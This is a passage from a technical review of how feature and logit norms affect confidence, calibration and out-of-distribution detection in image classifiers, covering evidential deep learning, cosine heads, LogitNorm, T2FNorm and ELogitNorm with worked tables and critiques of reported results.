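In a three-class classifier with a bias-free ReLU head, multiplying the feature vector by 5 multiplies the evidence for each class by 5.

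| Feature norm | Evidence | Strength $S$ | Expected probabilities | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2, 0 | 9 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 5 times as long | 20, 10, 0 | 33 | 0.64, 0.33, 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 50 times as long | 200, 100, 0 | 303 | 0.66, 0.33, below 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first class has twice as much evidence as the second in every row, but the uncertainty drops from 0.33 to 0.01. The top expected probability can't rise above two thirds here, whereas softmax confidence would approach 1.

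This difference matters for calibration because an evidential classifier's confidence can be measured in two ways, as $1-u$ or as the top expected probability. *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026) defines ECE for both. In the last row of the table, $1-u$ is 0.99 and the top expected probability is 0.66. If the classifier were right about two thirds of such images, it would be badly overconfident by the first measure and well calibrated by the second.

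Some evidential classifiers compute evidence with an exponential function instead of a ReLU. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) warns that this can make evidence grow aggressively. A logit of 3 gives evidence of about 20, and doubling the feature norm doubles the logit to 6, which raises the evidence to about 403.

### Why the true class's evidence can keep growing

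Sensoy and colleagues trained their classifier with a squared-error loss and a penalty on misleading evidence. The squared-error part for one image is

$$\sum_k (y_k - \hat{p}_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The first sum is the error of the expected probabilities, and the second is the spread of the Dirichlet distribution. The researchers proved that adding evidence for the true class always reduces the first sum.

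The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the classifier's Dirichlet distribution is from the flat one that represents no evidence. Before calculating it, the researchers set the true class's $\alpha_k$ to 1, so that the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes. They wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for images that the network cannot classify correctly.

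The next table shows the consequence for three classes when the two wrong classes have no evidence. The last column shows what the penalty would be if it also covered the true class.

| Evidence for the true class | Squared-error loss | Usual penalty | Penalty on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0 | 6.58 |

With the usual penalty, no finite amount of evidence minimises the loss. Cross-entropy has the same property, but squared error flattens quickly as evidence grows. Raising the evidence from 100 to any larger amount lowers the loss by less than 0.001, so training only weakly favours further growth. Sensoy and colleagues chose squared error partly because two logarithmic losses had produced excessively strong beliefs in their experiments.

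Tang and colleagues argue that the unpenalised class encourages the network to enlarge its features and weights, and that this makes the network turn random noise into large amounts of evidence. The loss supports the first step, but the second also requires noise to produce long feature vectors or match a class well, which the loss does not imply.

### VI-EDL's penalty and evidence ceiling

VI-EDL is named after variational inference, which uses a simpler distribution to approximate one that is too difficult to calculate. Tang and colleagues treat the class probabilities as unknown, start from a flat Dirichlet distribution and train the network to estimate how the image should change it. The resulting loss is the squared-error loss above plus $\beta$ times the KL penalty on all classes, including the true one. The researchers increase the penalty gradually during the first epochs.

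Earlier work had already penalised all classes. Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, combined such a penalty with a logarithmic loss and showed that the best evidence for the true class is then one divided by the penalty's weight. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, independently derive an all-class penalty and object that leaving out the true class obscures the probabilistic meaning of the loss. Neither method depends on a cosine layer, which VI-EDL adds as follows:

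$$e_k = \text{Softplus}\big(\gamma(\cos\theta_k - m)\big), \qquad \text{Softplus}(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$$

The softplus of $x$ is close to zero when $x$ is very negative and close to $x$ when $x$ is large and positive. The layer subtracts the margin $m$ from the cosine, then multiplies the result by the scale $\gamma$. Unlike the margins in face recognition, this one applies to every class and stays in place after training, so it acts as a similarity threshold.

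A cosine cannot exceed 1, and Softplus always rises with its input. The evidence for any class therefore satisfies

$$e_k \le E_{\max} = \text{Softplus}\big(\gamma(1-m)\big)$$

The strength $S$ is then at most $K(1+E_{\max})$, so the uncertainty is at least $1/(1+E_{\max})$. For example, a scale of 20 and a margin of 0.5 limit the evidence to about 10 per class, so the uncertainty cannot fall below 0.09, however long the feature vector is. If only one of ten classes reaches that limit and the others have no evidence, the uncertainty is 0.5.

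But training adjusts both $\gamma$ and $m$, so the formula alone does not guarantee a low ceiling. If training raises the scale from 20 to 200, the ceiling rises from 10 to 100. This growth reduces the squared error but increases the penalty. Once training ends, the ceiling is fixed and a developer can calculate it.

Tang and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to have a low cosine with every prototype and therefore almost no evidence. A feature vector at right angles to every prototype has that little evidence only if the margin is large enough. With ten classes and a scale of 20, its uncertainty is almost 1 at a margin of 0.5 but 0.59 at a margin of 0. If noise turns the vector towards a prototype, its evidence can reach the maximum.

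The penalty weight $\beta$ strongly affects confidence. Suppose a ten-class classifier assigns no evidence to the nine wrong classes. The table shows the evidence for the true class that minimises the loss, calculated from the formula.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Evidence for the true class | Top expected probability | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
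| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.97 |

Tang and colleagues give $\beta$ as 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but elsewhere they say they chose it from values between 0.01 and 0.1 for every dataset. At 0.5, the loss would make an accurate classifier severely underconfident by pushing its confidence towards only 0.13. That alone would not prevent the classifier from detecting noise.

The researchers also derive an upper bound on the loss for new images. The bound rises with the parameters of the initial Dirichlet distribution, which they require to be at least 1, so it is lowest when every parameter is 1, the value Sensoy and colleagues used. This supports the formula $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, although the setting with the lowest upper bound need not have the lowest loss.

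### Detection of noise and unknown classes

Tang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of eight types of blood cell, and averaged the results over five runs. In the noise test, they added Gaussian noise of three strengths to CIFAR-10 images and measured how well each method distinguished the noisy images from clean ones.

The strongest competing method was F-EDL, which Yoon and Kim (2025) introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*. It replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one that can have several peaks, for example when an image could be either a 7 or a 9. The first three columns of results show the AUROC for each noise strength, and the last shows the FPR95 for the strongest noise.

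| Method | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.20 | FPR95 at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.512 | 0.537 | 0.559 | 93.8% |
| Standard evidential | 0.532 | 0.612 | 0.688 | 77.3% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.579 | 0.713 | 0.825 | 51.2% |
| F-EDL | 0.594 | 0.758 | 0.892 | 41.3% |
| VI-EDL | 0.622 | 0.815 | 0.986 | 24.1% |

VI-EDL does best at every noise strength. The standard evidential classifier's AUROC is also above 0.5 throughout, so it tended to give noisy images higher uncertainty, and therefore less total evidence, than clean ones. On CIFAR-10, noise seems to lower the standard classifier's evidence too little rather than raise it.

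The reported standard deviation of 0.026 for VI-EDL's AUROC at the strongest noise must be wrong if the other figures are right. An FPR95 of 24.1% means that 24.1% of noisy images score above the lowest-scoring 5% of clean ones, so the AUROC can be at most 0.988. The FPR95 varies little between runs, so no single run could exceed about 0.990. Five runs with a mean of 0.986 and none above that limit could not have such a large standard deviation.

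The blood-cell experiment provides better evidence of the problem VI-EDL is meant to solve. The unknown images showed bowel tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs. The standard evidential classifier had an average AUROC of 0.299, so an unknown image usually got more evidence than a blood cell. VI-EDL reached 0.753, and the best of the other methods reached 0.648. The average FPR95 was 97.1% for the standard classifier and 37.4% for VI-EDL. The unknown images differ from blood cells in many ways, so these results do not show whether the excess evidence came from the length or the direction of the feature vectors.

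On CIFAR-10, VI-EDL's AUROC was 0.936 for house numbers, 0.879 for flowers and 0.876 for CIFAR-100. Tang and colleagues report a mean of 0.913, but these three values average 0.897. They also give the mean of the runner-up, Re-EDL, as 0.896 instead of 0.883, so VI-EDL's corrected lead is about 0.014. VI-EDL's FPR95 for house numbers was 19.1%, much lower than F-EDL's 45.4%. For CIFAR-100, it was 65.6%, higher than Re-EDL's 57.7%.

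A last test used 1,000 road scenes from the BDD100K driving dataset, half with synthetic rain and half with synthetic fog. VI-EDL's mean uncertainty was 0.4126 on normal scenes and 0.5806 on the altered ones. The difference is 0.1680, but the paper gives 0.1380, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. F-EDL's mean uncertainty rose by 0.0648 and Re-EDL's by 0.0298. These averages do not show how often a normal scene had higher uncertainty than an altered one.

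### The layer, the penalty and the norm

Tang and colleagues also trained VI-EDL without the penalty, without the cosine layer and without either. The table also includes their separate result for a standard evidential classifier, which has the usual penalty on wrong classes. The last three columns give the AUROC for unknown images.

| Version | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Flowers | CIFAR-100 |
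|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.9% | 0.333 | 0.651 | 0.618 |
| Cosine layer only | 80.3% | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.788 |
| All-class penalty only | 73.9% | 0.825 | 0.734 | 0.784 |
| Both | 92.3% | 0.936 | 0.879 | 0.876 |
| Standard evidential | 82.0% | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.826 |

The cosine layer alone raises the AUROC for house numbers from 0.333 to 0.815. This gives only limited support for ignoring the norm, because the penalty alone achieves slightly more with an ordinary head, and the starting network is poor, misclassifying a third of CIFAR-10. The version with only the cosine layer is barely better than the standard evidential classifier on house numbers and worse on the other two datasets.

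Accuracy varies by 25 percentage points between the four ablation versions, which could explain part of the difference in detection. A network that has learned clearer features for the known classes may separate unknown images better whichever head it uses. The combination works much better than either part alone, perhaps because the penalty limits the learned scale, but the ablation does not test this explanation.

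Replacing the head also changes how the network learns, so the ablation cannot isolate the effect of the feature norm. None of these experiments lengthens a feature vector while keeping its direction the same. The noise results cover only detection, not accuracy or ECE on noisy images.

Other evidential classifiers respond to corruption without a cosine layer. Liu and colleagues found that their classifier's uncertainty rose with severity for snow, brightness, pixelation and shot noise on CIFAR-10-C. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling* compared two classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 that differed only in how gradually the KL penalty increased. When it increased gradually enough, the strength $S$ stayed bounded and accuracy improved steadily. A well-chosen penalty may therefore be enough to control the evidence.

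Whether standard evidential classifiers outperform softmax also depends on the experiment. Yoon and Kim tested VGG-16 networks, an older convolutional design, on 19 types of corruption and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Like AUROC, AUPR is higher when a score separates two groups better. At the worst severity, AUPR was 70.2% for the standard evidential classifier, 75.0% for softmax confidence and 78.7% for F-EDL. In Tang and colleagues' noise test, the standard evidential classifier did better than softmax. The networks, corruptions and scores all differed, so a ranking from one test may not hold in another.

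### What the stated uncertainty measures

Sensoy and colleagues describe $u$ as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink as a classifier sees more training data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that many evidential losses do not have this property. With a logarithmic loss and an all-class penalty of weight $\lambda$, the ideal output for an image is

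$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, p(k \mid x)$$

where $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ for that image. The total evidence is $1/\lambda$, a number that the developer chooses. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the uncertainty is 10/110, or 0.09, and unlimited training data would not reduce it. In experiments with training sets of different sizes, accuracy rose with more data while the uncertainty of several evidential classifiers hardly changed.

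The proof also covers VI-EDL's loss, which is squared error with an all-class penalty, although the ideal output then has no simple formula. A cosine layer can limit the evidence the network produces, but it does not make the target depend on the amount of training data.

Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential classifiers are better understood as detectors of unknown inputs, similar to those that use the energy score. When they varied $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, smaller values always improved detection. A smaller $\lambda$ means more evidence on known images, up to a target of 10,000, so large amounts of evidence do not in themselves harm detection, as long as unknown images get less.

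Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that detection needs only relative uncertainty. Good detection results therefore do not show that an uncertainty of 0.4 means anything by itself. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts this criticism and uses evidential learning as a practical approximation, with early stopping and an extra penalty to keep the predicted distribution from collapsing to a single point.

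Yoon and Kim reply with an experiment in which they trained classifiers on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. F-EDL's average uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, while the standard evidential classifier's did not change consistently. They acknowledge that F-EDL still relies on added regularisation to control its uncertainty. Liu and colleagues instead reinterpret $u$, showing that for large $S$ it is proportional to a standard measure of how spread out the predicted class probabilities are. They accept that $u$ need not vanish with more data.

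Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on different random subsets of the data, then training one evidential classifier to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The method makes the uncertainty depend on the data, and it improved detection, but it requires training many networks.

Tang and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car using VI-EDL could alert its driver when the uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. But the loss favours an uncertainty of 0.21 or 0.97 for the same perfectly classified image, depending on $\beta$, so a threshold that suits one trained model could be useless for another. Developers would have to set the threshold separately for each model, using images with known labels and realistic damage.

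## What happens if the norm is removed only during training?

A cosine head ignores the length of the feature vector during both training and classification. Other methods normalise only during training, so that the network cannot lower its loss by producing longer vectors, and then use the raw values to detect unfamiliar images. Images of known classes then have much longer vectors than images of unknown classes, which makes the unknown ones easier to detect. Accuracy on clean images stays the same or drops slightly. However, raw confidence can become far too low, so a developer has to rescale it before using it as a probability. The few tests on corrupted images of known classes cover accuracy and detection but not calibration.

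### The LogitNorm loss

Cross-entropy can keep lengthening the logit vector after a network already classifies most training images correctly. To prevent this, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, divide the logit vector by its own length before the softmax. Their loss, LogitNorm, is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\|f\|)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i/(\tau\|f\|)}}$$

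where $f$ is the logit vector, $f_y$ is the logit of the true class, and $\tau$ is a temperature that the developer chooses. The vector that enters the softmax always has a length of $1/\tau$.

For example, the logits 4, 2 and 1 form a vector of length 4.58, and dividing by that length gives 0.87, 0.44 and 0.22. The doubled logits 8, 4 and 2 give the same numbers and therefore the same loss. With ordinary cross-entropy, doubling the logits would cut the loss from 0.17 to 0.02 if the first class is the true one. With LogitNorm, the network can lower its loss only by changing the direction of the vector, and so the ratios between the logits.

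The fixed length also limits how low the loss can go. No entry of a vector of length $1/\tau$ can be above $1/\tau$ or below $-1/\tau$, so the true class can lead any other class by at most $2/\tau$. With $k$ classes, this gives the bound that Wei and colleagues prove:

$$L \ge \log\left(1 + (k-1)\,e^{-2/\tau}\right)$$

No network can reach this bound when there are more than two classes. If the true class's entry is $1/\tau$, that entry alone accounts for the vector's full length, so the other entries must be 0. The best possible vector gives all the wrong classes the same slightly negative entry, and the true class's entry then exceeds theirs by $\sqrt{k/(k-1)}/\tau$, only a little more than $1/\tau$. The table shows both values for ten classes.

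| Temperature $\tau$ | Proved bound | Lowest loss a network can reach | Confidence at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.42 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | below 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | practically 0 | practically 0 | above 0.999 |

A large $\tau$ causes the same difficulty as a small scale in a cosine head. Wei and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.04 for CIFAR-10. They chose it by training networks with different values and testing how well each one detected images of Gaussian noise, which they say takes a lot of computation.

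### Short logits at test time

At $\tau = 0.04$, the normalised logits can still produce a confidence near 1. The effect on confidence appears after training, when Wei and colleagues apply the ordinary softmax to the raw logits. The loss does not depend on the length of these raw logits, so weight decay can shrink them without increasing it. This may be why they end up so short. The next table gives their average length in a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The FPR95 is an average over six collections of unknown classes, with confidence as the score.

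| Training loss | CIFAR-10 images | House numbers | Ratio | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.2 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on logit length | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.1 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.0 | 15.7% |

The penalty made the logits almost as short as LogitNorm did, but it made detection worse, so short logits alone are not enough to improve detection. Detection improved when the logits of unknown images became much shorter than those of known ones.

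LogitNorm also raised the average AUROC from 0.916 to 0.969. On CIFAR-100 it reduced the average FPR95 from 79.8% to 58.5%, but it made almost no difference for photographs of scenes (81.1% and 80.2%). Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within 0.2 percentage points of cross-entropy in three networks.

The calibration results depend heavily on whether the developer rescales the logits. These are the ECE values on clean test images:

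| Dataset and scaling | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, raw logits | 0.032 | 0.670 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-100, raw logits | 0.117 | 0.705 |
| CIFAR-100, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.017 |

The raw values are poor because the logits are too short. With ten logits of length 1.48, no class can get a probability above 0.35, yet the network classifies about 95% of the images correctly. LogitNorm replaces mild miscalibration with severe underconfidence, which a single temperature below 1 can correct on clean images. After that correction, LogitNorm's advantage over cross-entropy is 0.005 or less.

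### Logit length and feature length

LogitNorm normalises the logits, not the features. A long feature vector can still produce short logits if the class vectors are short, or if it points mostly in directions that the head does not use.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, relate the two lengths by

$$\sigma_{\min}\|z\| - \|b\| \;\le\; \|f\| \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}\|z\| + \|b\|$$

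where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest factors by which the head's weights stretch a vector. They conclude that the logit norm is roughly proportional to the feature norm. The upper limit always holds. The lower one is less useful, because a head that turns 512 features into ten logits must map at least 502 independent directions to zero. For a feature vector in those directions, $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0 and the lower limit says nothing.

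In practice, LogitNorm shortens both the feature vectors and the head's weight vectors. In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2024) found that it reduced the average feature norm of CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-18 from 6.16 to 1.90. The head's weights also shrank, and the positive ones averaged 0.032 instead of 0.107. Regmi and colleagues see these small, even weights as a weakness because they let features irrelevant to a class contribute to its score.

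### T2FNorm and the mismatch between training and scoring

Regmi and colleagues therefore normalise the features instead of the logits. Their method, T2FNorm, treats the feature vector differently depending on the task.

| Task | What enters the head |
|---|---|
| Training | Feature vector divided by its length and by $\tau = 0.1$, so its length is always 10 |
| Choosing a class | The same |
| Checking for unknown classes | Feature vector divided only by $\tau$, so it is ten times its raw length |

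The head is an ordinary linear layer whose class vectors can have different lengths, so it is not a cosine head even during training.

The measured feature norms show why the mismatch helps. They come from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 images | Unknown classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
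| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

When T2FNorm checks for unknown classes, the feature vector of a typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 9, close to the 10 used in training, while that of a typical unknown image has a length of only 1.5. Suppose both vectors point in the same direction, and the head (without biases) would give scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to a vector of length 1 in that direction. The known image then gets a confidence of 0.996 and the unknown one 0.59. If both vectors were normalised to length 10, both images would get 0.998 and the score could not separate them.

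Much like Park and colleagues, Regmi and colleagues attribute the short vectors to the lack of known-class features in unknown images. But T2FNorm's loss does not depend on the raw length of the feature vector, so it does not guarantee that known images will have a norm near 1. If their norms had settled at 0.1 instead, the classifier's confidence on them would also have been low.

In the most direct test of the mismatch, the researchers normalised the trained ResNet-18's features during scoring as well as training. The FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 48.7%, close to the 53.4% of a network trained with cross-entropy. Most of the improvement therefore depends on using the raw length at test time. The network was the same in both cases, so differences in training cannot explain the increase.

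T2FNorm's improvement over LogitNorm depends on the detection score. The table gives the average FPR95 over three networks and nine collections of unknown classes.

| Known classes and score | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, confidence | 51.9% | 22.9% | 21.0% |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 34.5% | 55.3% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-100, confidence | 79.4% | 67.6% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 75.0% | 68.5% | 63.0% |

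With confidence as the score, the two methods are almost equal. With the energy score, LogitNorm does worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, although Wei and colleagues found the opposite (19.1% against 26.8%). They lowered the temperature in the energy formula to 0.1 to suit LogitNorm's short logits, whereas Regmi and colleagues treat energy as a score with no settings. This difference could explain much of the disagreement.

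Across the six combinations of network and dataset, T2FNorm's accuracy ranged from 0.6 percentage points below cross-entropy's to 0.2 points above it. LogitNorm's accuracy was lower in all six, by up to 1.2 points. T2FNorm worked well with any $\tau$ from 0.05 to 1, so it needs less careful tuning than LogitNorm. Regmi and colleagues did not measure calibration. A developer would also have to decide whether to report the confidence from the normalised features or the raw ones, because the two differ.

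### Scaling by the distance to class boundaries

Ding and colleagues found two faults in LogitNorm. The first, which they call dimensional collapse, is that the features of training images varied in fewer directions than with cross-entropy. Some narrowing is normal, since ten classes need only nine directions in the idealised state of neural collapse. But the researchers worry that too much narrowing discards information that some detection scores need.

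The second fault is that the features of unknown images gather near the origin. Ding and colleagues observed this with cross-entropy too and argue that LogitNorm encourages it. Their explanation is incomplete, because LogitNorm's loss does not depend on the length of the logit vector and so does not itself favour short vectors. Whether this is a fault is also debatable, since T2FNorm detects unknown images by their short feature vectors.

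Their alternative, Extended Logit Normalization (ELogitNorm), divides the logits by the average distance between the feature vector and the boundaries of its predicted class. If $p$ is the predicted class, this distance is

$$D(z) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i \ne p} \frac{f_p - f_i}{\|w_p - w_i\|}$$

Each term is the straight-line distance from $z$ to the boundary where classes $p$ and $i$ have equal logits. The loss is the cross-entropy of $f/D(z)$.

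This scaling also removes the effect of the feature norm. In a head without biases, doubling $z$ doubles both the logits and $D(z)$, so the scaled logits don't change. If all class vectors are the same distance $d$ apart, the predicted class's scaled logit exceeds those of the other classes by an average of exactly $d$ for every image. The spacing of the class vectors acts as the temperature, so the developer has no number to tune.

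Confidence then depends on how evenly that lead is spread across the other classes. With three classes and $d = 5$, a lead of 5 over each of the other two classes gives a confidence of 0.99, while leads of 1 and 9 give 0.73. An image close to one boundary therefore gets a lower confidence than one equally far from all of them.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that divides unknown classes into a similar group and a dissimilar group. For CIFAR-10, the similar group consists of other photographs of objects, and the dissimilar group consists of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table shows FPR95 with confidence as the score.

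| Known classes | Unknown classes | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 48.2% | 29.3% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dissimilar | 31.7% | 13.8% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 54.8% | 62.9% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dissimilar | 58.7% | 53.6% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet | Similar | 65.7% | 68.6% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet | Dissimilar | 51.5% | 31.3% | 27.7% |

ELogitNorm is better than LogitNorm in every row, though only slightly on CIFAR-10. It helps most with dissimilar classes. The paper's supplement describes the improvement as consistent across six detection scores, but in its table, ELogitNorm has a lower AUROC than cross-entropy with all six scores for the similar classes on CIFAR-100.

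The gain was very large with some scores. With SCALE, which rescales the features before scoring, the FPR95 for dissimilar classes on CIFAR-10 fell from 67.5% with cross-entropy to 13.2% with ELogitNorm. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found more generally that the best detection score varies with the geometry of the trained features. Comparing training methods with only one score can therefore be misleading.

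Accuracy depended on the length of training. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, ELogitNorm reached 94.5% and cross-entropy 95.1%. After 200 epochs both reached 95.1%, and LogitNorm reached 94.8%.

### Calibration depends on training and scaling together

Ding and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each loss and calculated its ECE with three versions of the logits.

| Training loss | Raw logits | Divided by $\tau\|f\|$ | Divided by $D(z)$ |
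|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.233 |
| LogitNorm | 0.587 | 0.041 | 0.523 |
| ELogitNorm | 0.267 | 0.047 | 0.018 |

Each network is best calibrated when its logits are scaled the same way at test time as in training. Training with ELogitNorm and then applying an ordinary softmax gives an ECE of 0.267, compared with 0.018 when the scaling matches. ECE therefore depends on both the loss and the scaling, so readers can't interpret a value reported for a "LogitNorm network" without knowing which logits were used.

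According to the paper's text, ELogitNorm has the lowest ECE whatever the scaling, but in the table, cross-entropy has the lowest ECE with raw logits and LogitNorm has the lowest with normalised ones. The table also leaves out temperature scaling. Wei and colleagues had reached an ECE of 0.007 with cross-entropy and temperature scaling, but on a different network, so it is unclear whether ELogitNorm improves on temperature scaling, the simplest remedy.

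### The three methods compared

The accuracy and detection figures below are for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The two detection tests used different unknown images, so the last column is not directly comparable with the others.

| | LogitNorm | T2FNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training normalises | Logits, by their length | Features, by their length | Logits, by distance to class boundaries |
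| When it normalises | Training only | Training and choosing a class, but not detection | Training, and also at test time for good calibration |
| Number to choose | $\tau$, 0.04 for CIFAR-10 | $\tau$, 0.1 throughout | None |
| Accuracy against cross-entropy | −0.7 points | +0.2 points | −0.6 points after 100 epochs, equal after 200 |
| FPR95, with cross-entropy in brackets | 22.1% (53.4%) | 19.7% (53.4%) | 13.7% (31.7%) |
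| ECE with raw logits | 0.587 | Not measured | 0.267 |
| ECE with matching scaling | 0.041 | Not measured | 0.018 |
| Tests on corrupted images of known classes | In later studies | None reported | One, mixed with other shifts |

Ding and colleagues did not test T2FNorm. They remark that it has not been shown to work with other detection scores, but Regmi and colleagues had reported such results. With ReAct, for example, T2FNorm reduced FPR95 from 41.6% to 18.5%.

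### Errors on known classes

LogitNorm can make unknown classes easier to detect but errors on known classes harder to detect. In their work on typicalness, Liu and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on both tasks. Each cell gives the result for cross-entropy, then for LogitNorm.

| Network | AUROC for errors | AUROC for house numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.841, 0.797 | 0.746, 0.834 | 72.0%, 70.3% |
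| Wide residual network | 0.875, 0.827 | 0.794, 0.891 | 78.6%, 77.2% |
| DenseNet | 0.858, 0.789 | 0.798, 0.873 | 74.6%, 73.8% |

In all three networks, LogitNorm made confidence more useful for identifying house numbers but less useful for identifying the network's own mistakes. Liu and colleagues attribute the poorer error detection to a greater overlap between the confidences of right and wrong predictions. The trade-off did not appear in a pretrained vision transformer, where the AUROC for errors was 0.889 with cross-entropy and 0.892 with LogitNorm.

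LogitNorm training also collapsed when they tried it on ImageNet, though they did not tune it extensively. Ding and colleagues later used it successfully on ImageNet by starting from a trained network.

### Tests on corrupted images

Wei and colleagues and Regmi and colleagues tested detection only on unknown classes. Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, independently tested LogitNorm on a mix of corrupted CIFAR images and images of unknown classes. The score had to separate correctly classified corrupted images from both misclassified corrupted images and images of unknown classes. The AUROC values are averages over 15 corruptions and six collections of unknown images.

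| Severity | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| 2 | 0.869 | 0.900 | 0.795 | 0.802 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.767 | 0.778 |

LogitNorm helps on CIFAR-10, and slightly more as corruption severity rises. On CIFAR-100, the two losses perform about equally. The test combines corrupted inputs with unknown classes, so the gain may come mostly from the unknown classes, as the results of Liu and colleagues suggest.

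Zhu and Zhang also adapted a pretrained vision transformer to CIFAR-100 by training only small added components. In this setting, LogitNorm did worse than cross-entropy, with an FPR95 of 49.2% at severity 1 compared with 33.8%.

Ding and colleagues ran a stricter test, known in the OpenOOD benchmark as full-spectrum detection. The detector should accept damaged or restyled images of known classes, so rejecting a blurry photo of a dog lowers its score. They trained on 200 ImageNet classes and added ImageNet-C, ImageNet-v2 and a set of artistic renditions to the images the detector should accept. The table shows accuracy on these shifted images, and the AUROC for dissimilar unknown classes with and without the shifted images included.

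| Training loss | Accuracy on shifted images | AUROC without shifted images | AUROC with shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.9% | 0.901 | 0.661 |
| LogitNorm | 44.2% | 0.930 | 0.724 |
| ELogitNorm | 44.9% | 0.936 | 0.736 |

Both normalised losses keep their advantage, but all three networks are often less confident on shifted images of known classes than on images of unknown ones. For similar unknown classes, all three had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.54 with shifted images, close to chance, with cross-entropy slightly ahead. Some of the low confidence is justified, since the networks misclassify more than half of the shifted images. The results combine three kinds of shift, so they do not show how the methods handle noise, blur or fog in particular.

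Neither study reports ECE on the corrupted images. This matters most for LogitNorm, whose confidence is unusable until the developer fits a temperature, normally on clean images. In ordinary networks, a temperature fitted on clean images often no longer calibrates confidence well as corruption increases. Neither study tests whether it does better after LogitNorm training.

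## Should the feature norm be discarded or made to respond to damage?

If damage shortens feature vectors, a cosine head discards information that could have lowered its confidence. Geometric Sensitivity Decomposition (GSD), a 2021 method, keeps the norm and retrains the network so that the norm varies more between images. It cut the ECE on corrupted CIFAR images by more than half. Other methods choose the class by angle and use the norm as a separate warning score. The right treatment depends on how a particular network's norm responds to damage, and a developer can measure that response.

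### The information a cosine head ignores

Networks trained on cosines often end up with an informative feature norm, although their loss does not depend on it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) describes networks trained to point their output vector towards a word vector for the correct label. Misclassified images and images from outside the training distribution had much shorter output vectors than correctly classified images. In *von Mises-Fisher Loss*, Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021) found that the norm separated right from wrong predictions better in a network trained with a cosine loss than in a standard one.

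The geometry of a training step offers a possible explanation. Lengthening a vector does not change its cosine with anything, so the quickest way to raise a cosine is to move the vector at right angles to itself. If a vector of length 3 moves by 0.4 in that direction, its new length is

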